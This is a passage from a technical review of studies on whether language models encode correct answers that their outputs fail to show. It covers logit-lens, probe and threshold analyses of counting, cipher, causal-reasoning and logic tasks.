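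To measure the prior on the cipher task, they asked the model to guess the answer before showing it the coded text. They then looked for this prior inside the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output weights to the hidden state at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. For each question and layer, they ranked the candidate words by these scores and compared that ranking with the ranking from the blind guess. They did the same for the other tasks. The rankings at most layers correlated significantly with the prior either on all questions or on none.

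Zhang and colleagues conclude that only some layers encode the prior. But with so much data, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. If all 10,000 of their cipher words entered each comparison, a correlation of about .02 would be enough. A layer's resemblance to the prior also doesn't show that the layer causes the wrong answer.

They therefore tried to change the answers. The table gives accuracy on each task.

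| Change | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| One extra line in the prompt | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Further training, all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Further training, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Steering towards the context | 9.5% | not tested | 3.9% |
| Removing a word-frequency direction | 19.8% | not tested | 6.7% |

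The extra line was "do not rely on your prior knowledge". It contained no information about the letters or how to count them, so the large gains on two tasks are the best evidence that Llama 3 could already do much of what those tasks required. They don't prove that it had computed the answer before giving a wrong one, because the instruction may have led it to work differently. The gain on the cipher was 2.6 points, which is small enough to be chance. Yet this is the task where the correct letters appear in the reply, so telling a model to ignore its prior may not help even when it has written out what it needs.

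In the original counting results, Llama 3's high accuracy on 40 or 50 letters also doesn't show that it can count. It was accurate when the length was a multiple of ten and scored 0% on most other lengths. A model that only estimated the length and rounded it to the nearest ten would produce the same pattern, and it would score 10% on lengths from 1 to 100.

The gains from further training could mean that it uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. To guard against teaching, Zhang and colleagues kept every test answer out of the training examples, so a model that correctly answered 43 in the test had never seen 43 as an answer during this training. This rules out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned a procedure. Joining first letters works the same way for every acronym, and a network that has learned to recognise rows of 42 and 44 letters may manage 43 without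 having known it before. The training was also more extensive than its 2,000 to 8,000 examples suggest, because the model went through them 50 times, for a total of 100,000 to 400,000 presentations.

As a control, the researchers trained the model to multiply three-digit numbers and to write a letter a given number of times. The answers to both tasks are all rare, so there was little prior to remove. Accuracy improved much less on these tasks. This supports the view that the training mainly removed a prior, but only if the tasks are equally easy to teach, and multiplication is surely harder to learn than joining letters. After training, the model's counting errors increased with the length of the row and no longer clustered around uncommon numbers, but this would be expected whether the training removed a prior or taught the model the task.

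Other methods failed to find a ready-made answer. Probes did well when the same answers could appear in training and testing, but their accuracy fell to 0% on answers they had not seen, so they had memorised the answers instead of reading them from the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues also steered the model along a direction that earlier work had linked to relying on the context over stored knowledge, which lowered accuracy. Removing a direction linked to word frequency helped somewhat with counting but halved accuracy on acronyms. If the model had computed a correct answer and the prior were easy to separate from it, removing the prior should have revealed that answer. The researchers suspect that the prior's encoding is too complex for a single direction to capture.

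The experiments are good evidence that Llama 3 could solve many of these problems. The evidence that it had already solved each problem and then discarded the result is strong only for ciphers like "infidel", where the letters can be read.

### Inferring a prior from a model's answers

A blind guess is one way to estimate a prior. Cheng and colleagues infer it instead from the probabilities a model gives to the same set of answers across many prompts:

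1. For each prompt, record the log-probability of every possible answer.
2. Subtract the log-probability of one reference answer from the others, which gives log-odds.
3. Subtract the evidence that the prompt itself provides for each answer.
4. Find the one set of log-odds that best fits what remains across all prompts.
5. Convert these log-odds back into probabilities, and estimate their uncertainty from how quickly the fit worsens around the best value.

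The fourth step finds the value of u that minimises

Σ‖yᵢ − δᵢ − u‖² / (2σ²) + τ‖u‖² / 2

where u is the prior in log-odds, yᵢ is the model's log-odds on prompt i, δᵢ is the evidence in that prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. The last term pulls the estimate towards even odds, with a strength set by τ. Cheng and colleagues search for the minimum numerically, but for m prompts the solution is simply

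u = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

The inferred prior is therefore an average, pulled slightly towards zero. If three prompts without evidence give log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 nats for one answer over the reference, and τ and σ² both equal 1, the estimate is 6/4 = 1.5 nats. With 200 such prompts averaging 2 nats, it is 1.99 nats.

The cipher check with random letters used 200 strings and 26 possible shifts, with δ set to zero. Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability on one shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. But the prompt included the term "Caesar cipher", which may itself have suggested 3. The narrow uncertainty ranges show that the average is stable across random strings, but it might change if the prompt were worded differently.

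The researchers also tested the method on artificial data with a known prior and prompts that favoured shifts of 12 or 18. It recovered the prior, whereas a plain average of the outputs did not. This worked because the evidence in each prompt was known and could be subtracted. With real models, Cheng and colleagues used only prompts that they assumed to be neutral. When a model miscounts 29 letters, the evaluator doesn't know what evidence the model extracted from the list and is trying to find out. The method can therefore measure a prior on neutral questions, but it can't yet separate the effects of prior and evidence in a particular wrong answer.

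The inferred prior shows differences that a single score hides. On questions about social groups that didn't give enough information to answer, Gemma 3 4B had similar stereotype scores for disability and religion. For disability, the prior put little weight on "unknown" and substantial weight on answers both for and against the stereotype. For religion, it put most of its weight on "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype.

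### Counting legs in altered pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often report the usual number of legs or stripes when the picture shows a different number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to game boards, among other changes. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were right about every unaltered picture. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar one. They counted the altered animals' legs correctly 2.12% of the time. The overall average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing scores 50%, and it falls to about 11% without them.

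A model that answers "four" when shown a five-legged dog may be giving the familiar answer or may have undercounted by one. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose by 21 points and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. The legs had not changed, so the backgrounds must have encouraged the familiar answer or distracted the models from the legs.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Many of the alterations changed the count by more than one, and each question offered four answers. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, although that figure is based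 on the majority answer of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

The familiar count made up 77% of the models' errors. If the models had picked randomly among the three wrong options, it would have made up a third. It also made up about 74% of the errors when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the multiple-choice format didn't cause the effect. The models reported the familiar count much more often when a part was missing (64 to 67% of the time) than when there were extra parts (22 to 36%).

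Recognising the subject of a picture seems to trigger the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), turning the picture upside down and calling the parts "items" improved accuracy in all 14 models tested on four of Vo's picture sets.

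It is less clear that the models had counted the legs correctly and then discarded the result. Vo and colleagues report that a probe counted legs with 95.26% accuracy from the output of vision encoders, the components that turn images into numbers for a language model. The extra leg was therefore detectable at that stage, but the language model may not have counted it. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 8B directed 35% more attention to the relevant parts of a picture when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Increasing that attention raised average accuracy by only 3.3 points across 14 open models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each. The simplest reading is that the models often recognised the animal and never counted its legs. The prior would then have supplied an answer the model hadn't worked out, rather than replacing a finished one as it did in the cipher.

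### Does written reasoning weaken the prior or defend it?

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect of plausibility in Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms, but it helps much less with altered images. When Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models on such images, turning on a reasoning mode in four of them raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all 16 that some images had been altered raised it by 4.3 points.

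Vo and colleagues found that as models reasoned longer about their pictures, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the share of familiar answers kept falling. Long reasoning seems to have weakened the prior without producing the right count, so the models gave other wrong numbers instead. However, the models chose how long to reason (o3 did not reason at all on 36% of the questions), and they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures.

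The prior can also shape the reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour likely words as it writes each step, and may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible answer. They couldn't check either suggestion because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such effects in three small open models whose reasoning they could read. They treated the probabilities a model gave when answering immediately as its initial belief, then had it reason before answering. Their most detailed analysis, of Mistral 7B on commonsense questions, found that when the model's initial belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and usually supported the original answer, even if that answer was wrong. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on these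 questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems.

Missing facts could also explain this apparent rationalisation, because a model that lacks a fact will lack it both when it answers immediately and when it reasons. Wan and colleagues gave the models the facts they needed for one set of questions, expecting reasoning to help more once the models no longer had to recall them. The benefit of reasoning grew from 3.5 points to 7.4 for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B, but shrank from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo 2 7B. Missing facts therefore can't be the whole explanation for all three models.

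Newer models can also use a familiar style of reasoning where it doesn't fit. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models real riddles and questions that only sounded like riddles but had literal answers. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the imitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reasoned literally about the imitations, but each of the other models looked for a clever answer on more than a third of them.

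A model can abandon a correct answer even when no familiar answer displaces it. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), DeepSeek and Claude correctly counted four entities in a sentence, but began to doubt the count as they kept reasoning and considered three instead. Nothing suggests that three was the more common answer.

Evaluators can't assume that a model's written steps are a better guide to what it can do than its final answer. If a program had joined the letters that GPT-4 wrote in its steps for the four-place cipher, the number of correct answers would have risen from 8 to 21 for nonsense words but fallen from 53 to 26 for common words.

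## Do hidden states rank answers better than output probabilities do?

An evaluator can score the same set of possible answers twice, once with a probe that reads a model's hidden states and once with the model's output probabilities. If the probe ranks the right answers higher, the model seems to hold knowledge that its outputs don't fully reflect. Several teams have made this comparison, and the probe has usually ranked answers better. But they trained the probe on labelled examples and gave the model few or none when measuring its output probabilities, so some of the probe's advantage may come from its training.

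### From judging answers to ranking them

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right from the hidden states at the words that contain it. They found that a model can encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error. The probes did not transfer well from one dataset to another.

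A probe can predict errors without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones to the same question, because it may only detect that a question is hard. Suppose a probe gives every answer to an easy question a score of .9 and every answer to a hard question a score of .1. The easy question has three right candidate answers and one wrong one, and the hard question has one right and three wrong. The probe has an AUC of .75 across all 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, counting ties as half, even though it scores right and wrong answers to the same question equally.

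Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing only answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring function S, which can be any method of using the model to score an answer:

K = number of pairs in which S(right answer) > S(wrong answer) / number of pairs

A K of 1 means every right answer, in any wording, scores above every plausible wrong one. Under this definition, knowledge is hidden when an internal scorer, which may use hidden states, gives a clearly higher average K than every external scorer, which may use only output probabilities.

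### One question, four scorers

Gekhman and colleagues compared three external scorers with one internal scorer:

- The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- The length-normalised probability is the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they are long.
- The verification score, known as P(True), comes from a separate prompt that shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. It is the probability of the letter for "correct", relative to the letter for "incorrect".
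- The internal scorer is a linear probe of the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer.

The paper illustrates the method with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine of the same name. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for two right answers and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

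| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Verification score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | .001 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo | Yes | .012 | .110 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW | No | .761 | .873 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | No | .001 | .114 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | .036 | .245 | .028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | .041 | ≈0 | .002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

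Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and lowers K to 2/8. The verification score ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count as a success.

Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But it scores all six answers below .5, even "Volvo Buses", so a threshold of .5 would reject them all. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced threshold or a fixed preference for the letter that means "correct" can't change K.

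### How much knowledge was hidden?

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom someone was married to, which company made a product, which label represented a musician or who wrote a book. Such questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at a temperature of 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each answer with a reference, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

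The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong answer sampled from the same model. They wanted the probe to learn what separates right from wrong answers when the model encodes the fact, rather than whether the model encodes it.

The probe had a higher K than every external scorer for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external scorer's, equivalent to a rise from .50 to .70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

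The verification score was the best external scorer in every case, which is why Llama's gap was so small. Llama's answer probabilities trailed the probe by much more. Its outputs therefore contained much of the knowledge it failed to use when answering, but only when it was prompted to check an answer instead of producing one.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when the right answer also had to have a probability below .01. Luck can explain only a few of these cases, because the published counts for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different candidates per question, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

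The wording of the answers may explain some of these results. The right answers in the probe's training set matched the reference text exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce stranger text. So the probe may have partly learned to recognise cleanly written names, which would favour the reference answers that the researchers added. A classifier trained only on the text of each answer would show how much this matters.

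The better ranking brought only a small gain in accuracy. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one percentage point over greedy decoding. K counts every pair equally, so a scorer can improve it by reordering answers far below the top, while accuracy depends only on which answer comes first. The probe's average accuracy rose to 32.0% when the candidates also included reference answers that the models had never produced. This comparison left out the verification score, the method that came closest to the probe.

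Under the study's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal scorer beats every possible external scorer, but the study tested only three external ones. None of the three corrected for how common an answer is in general, as PMI does, and none learned from labelled examples. The 40% gap is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what these probes add to output probabilities. A better probe might recover more, so the gap is not an upper limit on what the models know.

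### When the prompt contradicts common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a large gap on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as the premise that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang tested nine models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 such questions from CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

They say that a hidden state encodes an answer only if it meets three conditions:

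1. A linear probe recovers the answer that the prompt supports.
2. The same probe recovers the opposite answer from a counterfactual pair, a minimally changed prompt such as one that swaps cause and effect.
3. Control probes perform at chance. One control uses questions about made-up things, and another uses random directions in the hidden state.

The probe was trained only on questions that agreed with common sense. On questions that didn't, its accuracy was 96.9% to 100%, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Random directions scored 55% to 66%, a little above chance.

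Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fall back on common sense when they reply. The scores don't fit this explanation well. Common sense gives the wrong answer to all 80 questions, so a model that always followed it would score zero, but the models scored about half. Two of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B, answered Yes every time, and two others did so more than 90% of the time. This looks more like a bias toward answering Yes. Villuri and colleagues argue that misplaced thresholds may account for much of what researchers call hidden knowledge.

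The probe may also have had an easier task than the models. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it had to recover was partly confounded with the question's format. Its accuracy of .994 on Qwen2.5 7B corresponds to 159 out of 160, so they seem to have scored the probe on both versions of each question but the model on only one. If the probe only had to tell a question from its reversal, it could have relied on word order alone. A probe of the same model could already make this distinction for the commonsense questions at layer 4 of 28, with 98.8% accuracy.

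A stricter test used six kinds of short description, including direct causes, common causes and mere correlations. Qwen2.5 14B had to classify each description by whether one thing directly caused another. The probe and the model's answers were both right about all 24 descriptions of each kind. This supports the claim that hidden states encode causal direction, but it doesn't show that probing them is more accurate than using the model's answers.

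Qwen2.5 7B scored 26% when the prompt asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% when it offered the two causal directions as options A and B. As with the verification score, the outputs seemed to contain more knowledge than the first prompt revealed. However, Ding and Zhang's analysis of the token probabilities indicates that the right answer was always Yes in the first format and always A in the second, so a preference for No in the first and for A in the second could produce the same contrast. A preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored only about 38% when option A was "Yes", option B was "No" and A was again correct.

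The researchers also changed the hidden states to test whether the model used the direction they had found. Removing it at layer 27 eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its counterfactual pair, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This suggests that the direction matters to the output, although moving the state along it did not reliably change the answers. Replacing the whole state with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a random replacement. But layer 27 is the last layer, so this copies over the other question's answer and isn't evidence that the model had worked out the answer to the original question.

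### Recognising what a request needs

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether models represent what a user's request requires. They classified each request by whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it needed an action that would change something in the world, such as making a booking. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing and no action.

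The researchers trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. When they explained the classes to the same models and gave them four examples, the models got all three right for only 54.4% to 69.5%.

Most of this gap doesn't depend on access to hidden states. Choo and colleagues trained three classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, using only the text. The best, which counted short sequences of words and letters, scored 86.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model's own answers by 26 points, and this text classifier beat them by 18. Across the four models, the text classifier's gain over the model's own answers was between 65% and 83% of the probe's gain.

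The gap was also largest where the labels depend most on the researchers' definitions. Llama's answers were almost as accurate as the probe's on whether a request would change something (98.0% against 99.2%), but much less accurate on whether it needed outside information (78.8% against 97.3%). The second label depends on which facts the researchers expect a model to know already, and a classifier can learn this convention more easily from 1,600 examples than a model can from four.

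The probes still beat the text classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the answer. The probes got all three labels right for 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The hidden states therefore contain information about the request that simple text classifiers miss. Choo and colleagues don't report the models' own answers on this set, so it is unclear whether the probes would have beaten those too.

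### An unequal comparison

All three comparisons gave the internal scorer far more help than the output.

| Study | Labelled training for the internal scorer | Labelled help for the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer | None | K 40% higher on average |
| Ding and Zhang | 80 questions and their reversals | None in the main test | Accuracy of .97 to 1.00 against .35 to .53 |
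| Choo and colleagues | 1,600 requests | Four examples in the prompt | 92.5–94.8% against 54.4–69.5% |

A probe learns from its labels both where the relevant information lies in the hidden state and what the evaluator counts as correct. An evaluator could separate these two effects by using the same labels to train an output-based scorer, such as a classifier that combines the three external scores in *Inside-Out*. If the probe still ranked answers better, the hidden states would contain information that those scores lack.

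Worked examples can considerably shrink the gap between hidden states and output. Ding and Zhang found that examples with step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on one form of their question from 11% to 79%. They attribute the gain to a general rule the model learned from the examples, so it doesn't show that the model had the answer before seeing them.

A trained classifier may not need the model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes work by Xiao and colleagues in which predictors trained on several models' past answers predicted correctness about as well as probes of a single model. This is a serious problem for probes that score one answer at a time, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. It matters less for K, since the difficulty of a question can't help a scorer rank the answers to it.

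Even when a probe outperforms a model's output, the model may not have computed the full answer internally. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave models that read images eight cards describing items, and asked for three items that fitted a budget and were compatible with one another. Four models chose a valid set only 6% to 12.5% of the time. Probes could predict whether a given item belonged to the right set with an average AUC of .69 to .73. But cheap, light items are more likely to fit any budget, so a probe could beat chance on single items even if the model had not found the whole set. Dai and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the models had solved the problem internally.

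## Is the missing knowledge hidden, or on the wrong side of a threshold?

When a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the readout may have missed information in the hidden state, or the information may have reached the output scores without changing the answer because the threshold was in the wrong place. Villuri and colleagues designed their logic test to distinguish these two explanations. Their results mostly support the threshold explanation, at least for small models that give yes-or-no verdicts, but it can't account for every reported gap between probes and answers.

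### A model that says YES 1,200 times

The test consists of 600 arguments, made by writing out 30 patterns of logical argument on 20 topics each. The model sees the premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a conclusion that doesn't follow and differs from the true one by a single change in meaning. Of the 600 foils, 527 turn a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The others swap things or parts of clauses. For example, one true conclusion is that "the application builds successfully" and that a testing service marks the module as tested. Its foil swaps "application" and "module". A language model wrote these foils, so the researchers made 503 more using fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all".

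Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, also answered YES to all 503 extra foils. Listing NO before YES in the question changed nothing. When the researchers negated the question, so that NO became the right answer for valid conclusions, the model answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were for foils, where NO was now wrong. Invalid conclusions seem to have pushed the model towards the word NO whether or not the question was negated.

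The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict validity from the model's hidden states. A probe could do well by recognising argument patterns it had seen before, so they trained it on 29 patterns, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every pattern. They also chose the layer using only the training patterns, and layer 18 was the best every time. The probe had an AUC of .964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

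The AUC was still .897 on 73 foils that used the same words as the true conclusion, apart from a few changes in verb endings, so vocabulary doesn't explain this success. Plausibility explains some of it. Without the premises, a probe could still separate valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of .817, because many negated conclusions sound odd on their own. For foils that swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was .592 without the premises and .915 with them. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises, mixed with information about how plausible it sounded.

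### From the hidden state to one number

A verdict at layer 18 might still be lost before the answer. To see whether it reached the output, Villuri and colleagues examined the logit margin. With h for the final hidden state and w for a word's row of weights, the margin is

m = h · w_YES − h · w_NO = h · (w_YES − w_NO)

The right-hand side is a projection, which measures how far h extends along one fixed direction. Without any training, it ranked valid conclusions above foils with an AUC of .887.

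If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal spread, the AUC can be converted to d':

d' = √2 × z(.887) = 1.41 × 1.21 = 1.71

The researchers' direct measurement was 1.72. The verdict had survived almost to the last step, and the final comparison with zero erased it.

The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. This standard deviation covers valid and invalid conclusions together. With a d' of 1.71, it is √(1 + 1.71²/4), or 1.32, times the standard deviation within either class. Measured in the smaller unit, the overall average lies 4.6 × 1.32 = 6.1 above zero. The average for invalid conclusions is half of d' lower, at 5.2. The chance that an invalid conclusion receives a NO is then

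Φ(−5.2) ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million.

### Moving the threshold

If the errors come from a single misplaced threshold, moving it should correct them. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 argument patterns and tested it on the thirtieth. The best value was about 2.93 nats, which means accepting a conclusion only when YES has at least 95% of the probability shared between YES and NO. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. With a d' of 1.71, the best accuracy any threshold can achieve is Φ(1.71/2), or 80%, so the new threshold performed about as well as possible.

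Setting the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labelled answers, also gave 81.0%, though it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Zhao and colleagues' method of estimating the prior from a blank input did much worse, at 55.9%, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the choice of blank. The model's bias towards YES seems to depend on having a real argument in the prompt, so a blank input is a poor way to estimate it.

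The right threshold also depends on how the question is worded. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% on phrasings whose offset differed by two standard deviations.

Solved examples in the prompt had much the same effect as moving the threshold. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The AUC rose only from .880 to .893, so the model ranked the arguments nearly as well without the examples. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy might miss this and conclude that the examples had taught the model to judge arguments. The examples did change the ranking somewhat (the margins before and after had a rank correlation of .79), but the new order was only slightly more accurate.

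Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve and close to the probe's 89.8%. While reasoning, the model may have used information already in its hidden states, or it may have computed the answers afresh.

### Other prompts and larger models

Villuri and colleagues next varied the prompt, testing five models with three phrasings, two option orders and three pairs of meaningful answer words, for a total of 90 configurations. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy, with a rank correlation of −.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance.

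Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because moving the threshold away from the data must lower accuracy when the ranking stays the same. The ranking did stay roughly the same, which is the more informative result. Each model's AUC varied between prompts only one half to one eighth as much as its accuracy. When the researchers corrected the threshold for each prompt, the standard deviation of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's accuracy fell from 10.7 points to 2.2, so most of this model's apparent sensitivity to wording came from the threshold moving.

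The table compares three sizes of Qwen3 on the standard prompt.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | .887 | .979 | .980 |
| AUC of the probe | .964 | .989 | .989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

A new threshold hardly helped the larger models. The 8B model's free replies were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the 8B model's margin raised accuracy from 84.8% to about 94% with or without a fitted threshold, so this gain came from ignoring the unusable replies.

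The probe's advantage in AUC also shrank with model size, from .076 at 0.6B to .008 at 8B. At 4B, the probe correctly judged 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points above the model's, so it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

Training on human preferences does not fully explain the bias towards YES, because the base version of the 0.6B model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base 4B model's average was close to zero.

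### Three ways to lose a verdict

Villuri and colleagues turn these measurements into a diagnosis for models whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold error | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Misaligned readout | Near .5 | High | Read the hidden states directly |
| Absence | Near .5 | Near .5 | None, because there is no verdict to recover |

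They also call a misaligned readout "concealment", meaning only that the direction used for the answer misses the information. This can happen in a network that has no goal of hiding anything.

Most real cases are a mixture of both. In the 0.6B model, valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the readout direction and 2.28 apart along the best direction a probe could find. The readout therefore captured about 75% of the available separation, but a misplaced threshold kept it from showing in the model's answers. In the 4B model, both figures were 3.74.

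The ant test checks whether the method reports hidden knowledge when there is none. On walks of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B again said YES every time, but the margin had an AUC of only .538, and the probe, with 1,600 trials to learn from, reached only .581. The diagnosis is that the knowledge is absent, in the sense that a linear probe found almost no trace of it, though the probe might have missed information in a more complicated form.

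On walks of two or three moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of .587 and the probe .704. These convert to d' values of about 0.31 and 0.76, so the readout captured only about two fifths of the separation the probe found. Moving the threshold could raise accuracy to 56% at best, while the probe could reach about 65%. In this test, which rules out clues from plausibility, the model's main problem was its limited knowledge of the task, followed by a misaligned readout. This weakens the claim that most hidden knowledge is a threshold error, though this model had little knowledge to begin with. The 1.7B model fits the threshold account better. It was right 52.5% of the time on the ant test, but its margin had an AUC of .799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

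A readout can also be misaligned because it is still learning. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from throughout training. They used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" instead of "is". In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly after 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the total. The model itself still chose the verb at chance, and so did every combination of its hidden states with a readout from another intermediate stage of training.

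Chance accuracy doesn't prove misalignment, because a readout that always preferred "is" would also score 50%. An experiment with four small models gives stronger evidence that the readout can lag behind. Three of them differed only in how fast the readout learned, and the slower it learned, the larger the early gap between a probe and the model's outputs. The gap closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 with the others. He et al. also found that the Pythia models' outputs caught up with the probes on several tasks later in training, so this explanation applies mainly to models early in training.

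### Right on every error

Many claims about hidden knowledge come from a simpler experiment, in which researchers collect the questions a model answered wrongly and show that a probe gets many of them right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that a probe of the final layer was correct on 73.9% of the questions a model got wrong, and takes this as support for the view that the answer was "present but not used". But the model's accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so any probe that sometimes guesses correctly will beat it.

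Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample in which a probe finds the right answer every time the model gets it wrong, and the model's scores also keep all the information about that answer. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final hidden state is a copy of it. The model always gives answer 0 a score of zero, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 or −1, depending on which answer is right.

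| Right answer | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In a two-row version of the Qwen result, the model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the right answer is 1. A probe of the hidden state corrects all these errors, but so does answering 1 whenever the model's score for 1 is above −1.5.

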